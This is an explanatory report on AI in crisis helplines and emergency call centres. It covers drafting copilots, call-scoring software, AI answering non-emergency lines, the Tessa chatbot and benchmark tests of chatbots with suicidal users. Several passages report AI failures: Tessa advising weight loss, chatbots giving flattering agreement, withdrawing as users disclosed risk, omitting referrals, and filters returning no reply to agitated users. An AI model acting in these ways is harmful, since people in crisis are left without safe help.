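A counsellor who finishes the wrap-up in under 30 seconds may not have read all of a 150-word summary, which takes nearly 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Tech Matters found that counsellors often left the summaries largely unchanged. If a summary leaves out a suicide attempt, the next counsellor to speak to that person may not know to ask about it.

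Aselo's developers also tried to automate a task that counsellors did not find very burdensome. One helpline has 163 categories of problem, and counsellors choose up to three for each contact. The developers assumed that this was tiring and tested a language model on it. At two of three helplines, the model did better than a rule that always picked the three most common categories. But counsellors said that the long list did not overwhelm them, because they mostly used a few familiar categories. About two thirds of the labels did come from the ten most common categories. Counsellors did find it difficult to remember the definitions of similar categories. Tech Matters has paused this AI work and is redesigning the categories with the helplines.

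*Empowering Care*, eMHIC's republication of an article by Aselo's makers, puts the cost of a custom AI tool at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A small helpline that would save only tens of thousands a year with one might do better to hire another counsellor.

### AI that reviews recorded calls

Supervisors also have more calls than they can review. Protocall, which answers 988 and other calls, took about 560,000 calls in the year to June 2023, and its staff reviewed less than 3 percent of its calls. According to Protocall Services' *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI* (2023), major errors such as failing to ask about suicide could go undetected. Reviewers mostly picked calls at random, so a counsellor could also wait a long time for useful feedback. Research from 2007, cited by Lyssn (2023), had already found that crisis-line staff assessed suicide risk in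 only about half of calls.

Lyssn's software transcribes a recording and scores the counsellor within minutes. To train a model for crisis calls, Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) had people mark which of the 193,257 statements in 476 calls were part of a suicide risk assessment. In detecting any risk assessment at all, the model agreed with human raters almost as well as they agreed with one another.

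It was less reliable about details. The researchers report F1, which combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

The model's average F1 across the specific elements of a risk assessment was 0.86 for whole calls but 0.66 for single statements. An F1 of 0.66 could mean that the model missed about a third of the relevant statements and that about a third of those it marked were wrong. The software is therefore better at detecting whether a counsellor asked about a suicide plan during a call than at finding the statement in which she asked. Four of the researchers own shares in Lyssn.

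The two companies then ran a randomised trial with a $2.1 million grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Counsellors first worked as usual for four weeks while the software ran in the background. For the next 12 weeks, some received the software's feedback and others had only Protocall's normal supervision. *The Use of Voice-Based AI in 988 Crisis Counseling*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 81 participants and a completion date of October 2025. Neither company appears to have published the results.

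When the trial's results appear, the caller survey will deserve the most attention, because the other main measure of counselling quality is a score from Lyssn's own software. A counsellor who has spent 12 weeks learning what raises that score may get a higher one without being more helpful. In the survey, callers report whether their distress changed and whether the call helped. The counsellor helps them complete it, however, which may lead them to give more favourable answers.

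Software that checks every call may also give supervisors more to do. Reviewing 3 percent of Protocall's calls meant checking at most 16,800 a year. If software reviewed all 560,000 and flagged one in 20, supervisors would have 28,000 to look into. Those calls should contain far more real problems than a random sample, so the extra work may be worthwhile, but at that rate a centre would not be able to cut its review team.

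Counsellors would know that every call counted towards a score. WashU Brown School's *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* describes research that found transparent management helped 988 counsellors' morale as they adjusted to new performance expectations. The research was not about AI, but it suggests counsellors will want to know what the software measures and how managers use the scores.

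### Where the saved time goes

A drafting tool replaces some writing with reading. Suppose a counsellor needs 45 seconds to write a reply herself. A draft takes 15 seconds to request and read and another 10 to correct, so a usable draft saves her 20 seconds. If she discards the draft and writes her own, the reply takes 60 seconds. If she discards 30 percent of drafts, the average reply takes 35.5 seconds, about a fifth less than without the tool. If she discards more than 57 percent, the tool slows her down.

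Checking AI drafts carefully takes up part of the time they save. The quickest way for counsellors to save more time is to stop reading the drafts properly, which is also how automation bias lets errors through. If response times fall, a manager can't tell from that figure whether the drafts have improved or the checking has got worse.

Counsellors spend much of a text conversation waiting for the other person to write, so replying faster shortens it less than one might expect. The time saved is more useful for taking on another conversation. Counsellors in India said the copilot's benefits included taking on more cases and handling simultaneous chats more easily. Crisis lines that are short of staff have a strong reason to use a copilot to take on more conversations.

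The counsellors whom Pham and colleagues interviewed blamed their exhaustion partly on handling several chats at once and on long accounts of trauma. A counsellor who uses the copilot's drafts may type no more in three conversations than she used to in two, but she has to keep a third person's life in mind and has less attention for each. Some counsellors also reported that the drafts were less accurate when they had several cases open. Whether the copilot reduces stress over a year may therefore depend on whether managers let counsellors keep some of the time it saves. A survey in the first three months would not detect this longer-term effect.

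AI could also change the mix of cases that counsellors handle. Pham and colleagues suggest that a helpline might send people who are willing to talk to AI to an automated service, with a human available if needed, and leave the rest to counsellors. They compare this with proposals in medicine for AI to handle routine cases while clinicians concentrate on complex ones. They expect this to ease the pressure on counsellors. Counsellors would have fewer contacts, but a larger share of them could be high-risk. Suppose that 20 of every 100 contacts involve a high risk of suicide, and AI takes 40 of the other 80. The share of high-risk contacts among those left for counsellors would rise from a fifth to a third. A counsellor who still has six conversations per shift would go from about one high-risk conversation to two, with fewer easy ones in between to recover. To keep her load the same, the helpline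 would have to give her fewer conversations, which would use up some of the counsellor time that AI saved.

### Do counsellors lose skill?

A counsellor who relies on AI drafts may lose the ability to write a good reply, or never acquire it. One new volunteer in India worried that she would not develop the skills she would need when she moved from text to phone calls. Another refused to use the copilot because she wanted to learn for herself. But in the survey, 69.6 percent said the copilot had improved their skills. Neither group took a skills test, and people are poor judges of how their own skills change.

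The best-known measurement of AI's effect on skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland, which compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

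If AI caused that drop, even experienced people can lose part of a skill within months. But the study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* calls the evidence inconsistent because a later prospective trial found neither a loss nor a gain in skill. That trial seems to be the Norwegian one in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which counted how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

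Neither result transfers easily to a crisis line. Spotting a growth on a screen is a single visual task, while a counsellor has to listen, judge risk and build trust, and a drafting tool does only some of this. She can also choose when to use the copilot. But the Polish doctors had years of practice before they used the software, whereas a new volunteer may use drafts from her first shift. She may never learn the skill, and we can't estimate that risk from a study of experienced doctors.

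Such a loss would matter most when the tool was unavailable or unhelpful. Counsellors in India reported blank drafts, slow loading and failures to generate a reply. Some stop using the copilot when a client asks whether the counsellor is an AI. In each case, the counsellor suddenly has to work without it, perhaps in the middle of a difficult conversation.

### Using AI to train counsellors

AI can also help train counsellors. eMHIC mentions that the Trevor Project, a US line for LGBTQ young people, built a simulator so that new volunteers could practise without taking up more staff time. *Using GenAI to Train Mental Health Professionals in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025) examined whether interviewing a simulated patient made professionals more confident about assessing suicide risk, but larger studies with control groups still need to confirm its findings.

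In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test. They randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise by text with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback on their replies. The feedback identified and explained strengths and weaknesses, and suggested an alternative wording. The session took 75 minutes.

Novices who received feedback improved modestly at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations. Those who practised without feedback did not improve on either skill, and their empathy fell by 0.52 standard deviations. Afterwards, the two groups differed in empathy by 0.72 standard deviations, a large gap for so short a session.

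The researchers have a plausible explanation for the fall. The simulated patients resisted advice, so novices learned to give less of it, which was an improvement. But the patients reacted the same way to empathetic and cold replies, so novices who had no feedback gradually stopped trying to be empathetic. A simulator can therefore teach bad habits if its patients don't respond as people do.

The study did not test whether the improvement lasted or carried over to real clients, and software scored the skills. It does support distinguishing help during a reply from help after it. In this system, the novice had to write her own reply before she could see a better one, whereas a drafting copilot shows her the better one first, so she may never try writing her own. Louie and colleagues cite earlier research in which live suggestions distracted learners and made some over-reliant, sometimes leaving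 them worse off once the suggestions stopped.

Pham and colleagues reach a similar view from their own data. They worry that asking counsellors to approve complete drafts favours speed over engagement, and suggest offering smaller prompts, such as a safety flag or a single empathetic phrase, or limiting how often a counsellor can request a draft. Denmark's national youth line, Børns Vilkår, already has an assistant that follows the conversation and recommends reference material, so counsellors still write their own replies. Nobody seems to have compared these designs with full drafts.

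Simulated patients could also help show whether counsellors are losing skill. Before introducing a copilot, a line could have each counsellor handle a simulated conversation without AI, then a comparable one, also without AI, six months later. If only half the counsellors, chosen at random, had the copilot during those six months, the line could separate the copilot's effect from that of the extra experience. Human raters who did not know which counsellors had used the copilot could score both sets of conversations.

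## What happens when AI deals with callers on its own?

Emergency services that let AI deal with callers on its own mostly limit it to routine calls on non-emergency numbers. They publish how many calls the software handles, but none of the figures below shows how many emergencies it missed. In crisis support, tests published in 2026 found that general chatbots often recognise that a user is suicidal but then leave out a step a clinician would have taken.

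### A narrow use on 911

New Orleans lets AI answer some 911 calls, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), but only when every human call taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The software then works out whether the caller means the same crash. If so, it can give them information about the incident. Otherwise, it routes them to a person. The city's 911 agency has used the tool for about two years.

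The limits exist because one crash can bring many calls, and each takes up a call taker whom somebody else may need. The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes a similar idea for disasters in its *AI and NG 9-1-1 Fact Sheet*. After a building collapse, callers inside the affected zone would hear recorded safety instructions, while callers outside it would go straight to staff. Such a system would need to let anyone trapped in the rubble skip the recording and reach staff quickly.

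Location is only a rough guide to why someone is calling. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.5 hectares, which can include hundreds of homes in a dense neighbourhood. If a man's wife collapses in one of them while all the call takers are busy, he may reach the AI first. It should transfer him to a call taker once he explains, but he will probably have to wait, because the AI answers only when nobody is free. Without the AI he would also have waited, perhaps longer, behind callers reporting the crash.

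A caller with worse news about the same crash is a harder case. Suppose the first caller reported a minor collision and the fifth can see that a passenger has stopped breathing. It would be correct to link both calls to the same crash, but the fifth caller would still need to speak to a person. There appear to be no public figures on how often the New Orleans system misclassifies a call or transfers one to a person.

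### AI on non-emergency lines

AI more often answers the separate ten-digit numbers for noise complaints, towed cars and similar matters. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reported in October 2026 that an AI call taker named Ava had handled more than 35,000 calls within months in Lake County, Indiana. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reported that the Salt Lake Valley's emergency centre planned to start using an AI assistant on 4 December 2026.

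These systems have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *Ohio Police Department Lets AI Answer Non-Emergency Calls* reports that in Akron, Ohio, an assistant from the Seattle company Aurelian questions callers, and staff review what it has gathered before officers respond. Sending an officer still requires a human decision. A dispatcher in Anoka County, Minnesota, told CBS News that staff also supervise the AI's calls as it takes down details. If nobody is listening, the software decides alone whether a call is an emergency. A mistake in that decision could do the most harm, and a review after the call may come too late.

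Westcomm, a regional dispatch centre in Chicopee, Massachusetts, is preparing to have AI handle routine calls. Its April minutes (Westcomm, 2026) describe a system from the company Prepared that follows separate instructions for each type of call, such as a power outage or a question about gun licences. Each of the five communities the centre serves can set its own rules. The system transfers a call to a person if the caller mentions a medical emergency, a fire or a threat, is frustrated, or asks for a person, or if the system repeatedly fails to understand.

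Westcomm then tried the system on live calls for about an hour and a half. It handled 18 calls, roughly half of them from local police officers and firefighters, according to the May minutes of Westcomm (2026). These callers had not used the number that bypasses the AI, and they held full conversations without realising they were talking to software. The centre began working on a way to recognise responders' phones and put them through to a dispatcher.

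The trial revealed that problem, but it was far too small to test whether the AI notices emergencies. If one in 200 callers had an emergency, 18 calls would include none about 91 percent of the time. Staged calls, in which staff play callers with hidden emergencies, would test this much faster and put nobody at risk. Westcomm was not yet using the system routinely on 25 August 2026, when Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that the center hoped to switch within two months.

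### What the published figures leave out

Other centres report success rates from about 30 to 98.5 percent, though they measure success differently. The AI that answers Salem's police line in Oregon handles 60.7 percent of calls, above the 40 percent its managers wanted, according to OPB's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026). In Monterey County, California, an AI system resolved 2,920 of 9,635 calls, or about 30 percent, without a call taker in April 2024, the county's 911 director says in NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*. FOX 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls* cites the sheriff's office and the vendor as saying that Ava resolved 98.5 percent of non-emergency reports in that Florida county. A city in eastern Idaho told East Idaho News that its assistant had a "success rate" of 94 percent.

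None of these percentages is an error rate for emergencies. Suppose again that one caller in 200 has an emergency. Among 35,000 calls, 175 would be emergencies, and software that spotted 90 percent of them would miss about 17. Even if it missed all 175, it could still deal correctly with 99.5 percent of calls. A missed emergency might also count as a success, since the AI answered the caller's question and the call ended without a transfer.

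Arlington County, Virginia, has published a fuller account of its system in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, by its operations manager, Kane. (PSAPs, or public safety answering points, are centres that answer 911 calls.) The system asks why the person is calling and compares the answer with phrases from earlier calls. If it finds a match, it asks the caller to confirm the subject, offers to text a link to the right web page and then ends the call. Callers can opt out at several points and join the queue for a call taker.

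Between May 2024 and February 2025, callers used these automated routes 74,601 times, or about 285 times a day. Administrative calls fell by 22,167 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. Not all of that drop is due to AI, because the county had also hired a contractor to take reports of towed vehicles. Staff had entered 19,318 of those reports in 2022. Kane's paper does not report how many callers solved their problem with the link, how many had to call again, or whether any had an emergency.

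Centres could fairly easily measure how often their AI misses calls that should go to a person at once. East Idaho News reports that emergency communications officers review every call the city's assistant handles before they send responders. If the officers also noted each of these missed calls, the city could estimate its miss rate and list the phrases its software had failed to recognise. The review also protects the caller, but only if it happens within minutes.

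Operating limits can also widen over time. In Frontline Intelligence's *Tri-Cities Put AI on Their Fire Dispatch*, a fire battalion chief thinks a group of cities in Washington State was almost certainly right to begin with non-emergency calls, but sees "just non-emergency" as a first step toward wider use. Some dispatchers object even to AI handling non-emergency calls. In October 2026, a union in Onondaga County, New York, sued to stop the county from using AI on certain non-emergency calls (*Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, 2026).

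### Where a handover can fail

All these systems depend on the handover, in which the AI transfers a live contact to a human. The software has to detect danger, decide to transfer the call, connect the caller to someone and pass on what they have said.

Salem's system transfers a call if the caller says "dispatcher" three times or if the system detects a gunshot. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, the triggers include the words "fire" and "smoke" and background noises that suggest an emergency, according to TMJ4. The system in Benton County, Washington, also monitors the caller's voice for frustration or anxiety, according to the Tri-City Herald (2026).

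Single words are a crude way to decide when to transfer a call to a dispatcher. Arlington's staff handled 24,097 calls about fire alarms in 2022, many of them presumably from owners who have to tell the fire marshal when an alarm is out of service. A system that transferred every caller who said "fire" would send those calls back to the dispatchers it was meant to relieve. A stricter trigger could miss somebody who smells burning but hasn't seen a flame. Tone of voice is no safer, because some people stay calm in an emergency and many sound angry about minor problems such as a towed car.

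Some callers cannot say openly what is wrong. After the news about New Orleans, one online commenter asked what would happen to a caller who had to be discreet and pretended to order a pizza. A human call taker may notice that the order makes no sense and ask yes-or-no questions. Software could learn to do the same, but a centre would have to test it on such calls before relying on it.

**Deciding to transfer.** The software may detect a sign of danger but rate it too weak to transfer the call. It may also keep a caller on the line when it can't interpret their words. If it transfers callers only after three failed attempts of ten seconds each, someone whose speech is slurred by a stroke would wait half a minute to reach a person, even though slurred speech is itself a reason to send an ambulance. A centre can shorten this delay by transferring callers after one failed attempt, but staff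 would then take more routine calls.

Reporters from a local television station called Waukesha County's AI assistant and described chest pain. It told them to stay on the line for a dispatcher or hang up and dial 911, and it transferred them, according to CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls*. The reporters were well and described an obvious symptom. A frightened caller given the same options might hang up, then faint before dialling 911.

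When the AI transfers a call, someone also has to be available to take it promptly. If the call joins the ordinary non-emergency queue, a person with chest pain waits behind people with parking complaints, so the transferred call needs the same priority as a 911 call. It may also lack the location data that normally come with a 911 call, which makes the address the caller gave the AI vital. On a crisis line at night, the AI may correctly decide that someone needs a counsellor when none is free.

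**Passing on what the caller said.** At Westcomm, the AI's transcripts would not go directly into the dispatch centre's records system, so staff would have to transfer them by hand. Even if the two systems were connected, a dispatcher has no time to read a long transcript while someone waits. She is likely to start over, wasting the time the caller has already spent with the AI. A short note with the address, the callback number and the reason for the transfer would help more than a full transcript.

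An AI's quick summary of a call can mislead the dispatcher. If the software records "he isn't breathing normally" as "he is breathing normally," the dispatcher may skip the question about breathing. It is probably safest for the dispatcher to take the address from the summary, confirm it, and ask again about consciousness and breathing. Repeating questions is harder on callers to a crisis line, because a person who has just told a machine that he wants to die must then say it again to a stranger.

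### When an emergency arrives on the wrong line

People do not always know that they have an emergency when they call. ClickOrlando (2025) describes a caller who reported a crash with no injuries to Volusia County's AI assistant. When the passenger mentioned chest pains, the AI transferred the call to a 911 dispatcher. The transfer was the right response, and the call shows why it is not enough to ask only at the start whether the caller has an emergency.

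An AI that answers calls should be compared with what would have happened to the same caller before. The greeting planned for Waukesha's AI is 31 words long and tells people with an emergency to hang up and dial 911. It takes about 12 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, while a dispatcher who gives the county's name and his own needs two or three. But when dispatchers there are busy, they put non-emergency callers on hold. A caller with chest pain who reaches the AI at once may get help sooner than one who waits three minutes for a person.

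The AI could miss more emergencies than a dispatcher would and still speed up help for most of them. To find out, a centre would need to compare how long callers with emergencies waited before and after it introduced the AI. It would also need to count separately the callers with emergencies whom the AI never transferred, because the average wait can be short even if a few people got no help.

### The withdrawal of Tessa

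Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, is a well-known example of AI going wrong in crisis support with no human in the conversation. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, decided to close its long-running human helpline and planned to keep offering Tessa. It withdrew the chatbot at the end of May, just before the helpline was due to close, after an activist, Sharon Maxwell, published answers in which Tessa recommended counting calories and losing weight. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse.

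Researchers designed Tessa to send messages that people had written in advance. Cass, the company that ran it, later added generative AI. NEDA said it had not approved this, while Cass said its contract allowed the change. The addition moved Tessa from Category A to Category D in the Utah group's scheme, so evidence about the scripted version no longer applied to the product people were using.

Today's models write far better than Tessa did, but the management failure could easily happen again, because a vendor can update a model without a helpline's staff noticing any difference in its everyday answers. A helpline that relies on an AI system would need notice of each change and a set of test conversations to rerun before callers used the new version.

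### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

The newest tests cover general chatbots rather than helplines. These chatbots have no counsellor to take over a conversation and no supervisor on shift, and they may have been built mainly to answer questions or write code. The results are still informative because people in crisis use these chatbots, and similar models could power a helpline's own chatbot.

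The largest of these tests is by Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, from the data company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each one, a clinician also set out what a good reply should do, by heavily revising a model's draft, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. A model's score on a conversation is:

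score = total weight of the items its reply satisfied ÷ total weight of all items

If a list has items weighted 20, 10 and 10, and a reply satisfies only the first two, the reply scores 30 ÷ 40, or 75 percent. Three AI models judged the replies by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, their verdicts agreed with clinicians' slightly more closely than the clinicians' agreed with one another.

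The October 2026 paper covers 25 models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta's Muse models had the three highest scores: 88.4 percent for Muse Spark 1.2, 84.9 for Muse Spark 1.3 and 80.6 for Muse Glimmer 30B. Meta owns a large stake in Scale AI. The median was 71.4 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2. A separate panel of judges produced almost the same ranking, but the top-scoring model also wrote the longest replies, and adjusting for length moved it to seventh.

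The overall scores conceal large differences between skills:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

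The disclaimer result matters least, since the instructions for drafting the lists required such an item in every conversation. The low scores for calming the situation are more worrying, because a reply can be kind and harmless and still leave someone as close to acting as before. The models also did not do much better as the danger grew. Their average scores ranged only from 70.0 percent for users planning to harm themselves to 71.9 percent for those already acting.

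*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in *TIME* on 9 October, covers what appears to be the same research and reports that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to resources. This is easy to misread, because most of the failures were partial. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one practical step on the clinician's list, such as a particular crisis service. But when the researchers examined 200 of those conversations, 94.5 percent offered some route to human help. The remaining 5.5 percent correspond to only about 2 percent of all the conversations in which the model had fully recognised the crisis.

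Recognising the crisis may be the larger problem. Based on the published totals, models missed at least one item on recognition in about 32 percent of conversations. Some of these lapses were probably minor, since clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the person's distress or can show understanding in other ways.

A crisis line could programme its chatbot to offer a counsellor whenever it detects danger, so the model would not have to supply a phone number or select a service. This would prevent many failures to refer people, but it wouldn't help anyone whose danger the model had not detected.

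Safety filters can cause a different failure, in which the AI doesn't reply. One model in the test returned nothing in 7.5 percent of conversations, including 34.2 percent of those where the user's distress escalated but only 0.8 percent of those about planning suicide. On a helpline, an agitated person would get no answer, so the line would need a rule that a human is alerted immediately whenever the AI fails to reply.

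Rein and colleagues also asked 22 of the models to compare their own failed replies with replies that satisfied the missing item. The models lost most of their marks on items that they could apply correctly when told about them, but they did not prefer the replies that included those items. The researchers had given the models only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so clearer instructions from a helpline might improve its chatbot considerably.

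The conversations were also short, with three to five user messages at most. In a separate set of 20 deliberately difficult conversations of about 40 exchanges each, testers found at least one serious fault in 18. The most common fault was flattering agreement with the user. These results don't show how often long conversations go wrong, because all 20 tested one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and involved people trying to make it fail.

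Other research points to the same weakness. The company Mpathic tested six major models in 300 clinician-designed role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a 2026 evaluation in which a chatbot pulled back as users revealed more risk. Searching its replies for harmful sentences would miss this failure.

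In August 2026, Axios' *Study* (2026) reported research by the non-profit Transluce that found chatbots were getting better at identifying suicide risk. In a study published in October 2025, general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, failed to refer simulated teenagers in crisis to an appropriate resource in about a quarter of conversations, and companion chatbots such as Character.AI did worse, as Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reported. The tests used different conversations and standards, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much chatbots have improved.

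None of these results shows whether AI does better or worse than a crisis counsellor. In DistressBench, replies revised by clinicians scored 98.7 percent, but the clinicians could see the list of scoring items and had time to edit. A counsellor handling two conversations at once might score much lower. A direct comparison would give counsellors and software the same conversations without the list, and have judges score the replies without knowing which came from a counsellor and which from software.

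### Should AI ever hold a crisis conversation alone?

The most practical argument for autonomy is that some people now reach nobody, such as the 988 callers who disconnect before a counsellor answers. Software could answer all of them at once, at any hour. This argument assumes only that AI is better than no answer, not that it is as good as a counsellor.

That last claim isn't obviously true. If the AI seems warm but misses a suicide plan, it could reassure a caller who would otherwise have rung a friend or tried the line again. Helplines can also answer more people by hiring staff or sending more contacts to a backup centre. The argument is strongest for using AI during the minutes when every counsellor is busy, and weaker as a reason to let it handle the whole contact.

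A second argument is that some people will tell software what they won't tell a person. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and later died. Supporters of autonomous services could point out that she was willing to confide in a chatbot, and that one with counsellors behind it might have brought her to a person. Opponents could reply that the chatbot let her confide without alerting anyone who could help. One case cannot show whether she would have told a person if the chatbot had not existed.

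If the AI alerts a human whenever someone mentions suicide, people who chose it to avoid humans may stop being honest, but if it never does, it cannot get help for someone who has already taken an overdose. A service could tell callers at the start that it will keep the conversation private unless their life is in immediate danger, which is close to how crisis lines already work. The service would then depend on the AI to judge when danger is immediate.

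The risk of mistakes is not the only objection to AI autonomy. In *When Help Isn’t Fully Human*, Neville (2025) argues that people in crisis want somebody who can understand them, and that a convincing imitation of empathy does not meet that need. On this view, a chatbot could give excellent replies and still fail to provide what the person came for. Neville adds that people in acute distress may be unable to read or understand a service's terms for using what they say, so their consent means little.

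A helpline that offers AI only to callers who prefer it, or for whom no human is available, may still deter some of the majority who prefer a human. Neville cites an Australian survey in which about half the respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automation. Suppose 10,000 people would contact a line and 1,000 of them would give up before reaching anyone. If a chatbot kept 400 of those engaged but deterred 5 percent of the other 9,000, the line would gain 400 contacts with software and lose 450 with counsellors.

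That loss would depend on how the line used the chatbot. People may react differently to a chatbot that talks with them for five minutes than to one that replaces the counsellor, and their survey answers may not match what they do in a crisis. Neville's interviews also show that a line cannot guarantee human conversation just by not installing AI. Some Crisis Text Line volunteers said they used ChatGPT for ideas on how to respond, and one described pasting in parts of real conversations. The charity's current rules forbid this but may be hard to enforce.

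A crisis line could test the narrower use without closing any human service. It would randomly offer some people in its text queue a conversation with AI until a counsellor was free and give others the usual waiting message, with everyone keeping their place in the queue. The line could compare how many people were still there when the counsellor arrived, how distressed they were afterwards, and how quickly staff learned of a suicide attempt already under way. It would also need to follow up with those who left, because a person who logs off after talking to the AI may feel better or may have given up on getting help.

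## Do callers and counsellors accept AI, and are callers told?

In an Australian survey, about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis line that introduced AI, mostly because they wanted to talk to a person. Staff seem more open to it, at least for routine tasks. Services have not always told callers about their AI, and callers can't easily tell when it is in use. On an Indian crisis line where counsellors used no AI, a small but growing share of clients asked whether they were talking to a machine.

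### What crisis-line users object to

Ma, O'Riordan and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation*, asked Australians about Lifeline, the country's national crisis line. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they interviewed 1,300 members of the public by telephone and ran an online survey of 553 people who had contacted the line.

The question was whether people would support Lifeline using automation to collect information about callers, for example by measuring their distress, so that it could tailor its help. This is a modest use of AI, limited to advice. About a third of people said they would not support it, and about a fifth said they would. Of the 1,673 people who said how it would affect them, 837 said they would be less likely to use the line.

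About 70 percent of those who gave a reason said they wanted to speak to a real person. Many assumed that a machine would replace the counsellor, although the question was only about helping counsellors. The wording may have encouraged this assumption, because it began with a statement that a real person always answers and the next sentence started with "However".

The survey is therefore better evidence of fear of replacement than of attitudes to advice. In August 2026, a misleading headline about New Orleans's tool for crash calls likewise led some readers to think that AI was replacing 911 dispatchers, TechSpot reported.

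Other objections do apply to advice. One woman who had used Lifeline feared that software measuring distress could trigger an alert and send police or an ambulance when the caller only wanted someone to listen. Another worried that the line would favour some callers over others, as a queue ranked by risk does.

People who had used Lifeline were about as likely to object as the general public, once the researchers adjusted for age and other differences. People aged 35 or over had roughly 50 percent higher odds of objecting than younger adults. All these answers date from before ChatGPT, so they are a weak guide to what people think now.

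### What staff would accept

*Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* (Greaves and Colucci, 2025) covers a much bolder proposal, an "artificial volunteer" that would hold the conversation itself. In May 2024, Greaves and Colucci asked 13 volunteers and staff at Shout, a British crisis text line, about the idea.

The interviewees doubted that software could cope with unusual cases or that texters would believe its sympathy. One volunteer feared that people who already felt worthless would wonder why they had got a bot when somebody else got a person. But some interviewees thought that texters, who often apologise for burdening volunteers, might feel less guilty with a machine. Even the volunteer who raised the fear about bots argued that if the queue was four hours long and someone at risk was about to give up, talking to AI would probably be safer than talking to nobody.

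Their conditions were that AI should add to the human service, that texters should know what they are talking to, and that a person should remain responsible for safety. One volunteer wanted the system to flag serious cases so a human could check what the AI was doing. A trainer asked whether supervisors would still decide when to call the emergency services, since those decisions are rarely clear-cut. Shout's volunteers work under clinical supervisors, who sometimes notice a risk that a volunteer has missed.

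These safeguards conflict with another advantage that some interviewees saw in chatbots, which is that people might confide in one because they believed it would not call the police. A helpline cannot honestly promise that if a human checks every serious case. The study interviewed no texters, so its account of what they would want is second-hand, and all 13 interviewees had volunteered to talk about AI.

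Staff on emergency lines have answered questions about narrower uses of AI. Carey (2026), published in *Survey* in December, reported on 740 emergency communications professionals, who said AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers, but that prediction doesn't show whether they welcome or dislike the tools. The headline figure, that 42 percent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, includes centres that are only evaluating a product and may never buy it.

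An earlier survey appears to show more enthusiasm. According to Carbyne's *The Future of Emergency Response in 2026*, 86 percent of 911 telecommunicators are at least somewhat comfortable with AI assisting call-taking. Carbyne sells technology to emergency centres, and the figure includes people who are only somewhat comfortable. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* gives more detail from what appears to be the same survey. Among respondents already using AI, a quarter used it for live transcription and 19 percent for translation, while only 10 percent were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. So most of them had little experience of AI that judges urgency or talks to callers.

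None of these surveys asked people who had called 911.

### When clients suspect AI that isn't there

Nearly all Shout's volunteers have had a texter ask whether they were an AI. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, measured how often this happens on an Indian WhatsApp helpline run by the Vandrevala Foundation. They used a language model to search 75,777 conversations from May 2024 to March 2025 for clients who asked whether they were talking to a bot.

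Clients asked in 1,157 conversations, or 1.5 percent. The share rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025. Suspicion was probably more common than this, because the search excluded vaguer questions such as "Are you real?" and missed people who wondered but didn't ask.

All the counsellors were human and, according to the researchers, worked without AI assistance. The helpline seems to be the one where Pham and colleagues studied a drafting copilot, which was introduced in March 2025, the last month covered. A few counsellors may have secretly used AI against the rules. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many conversations.

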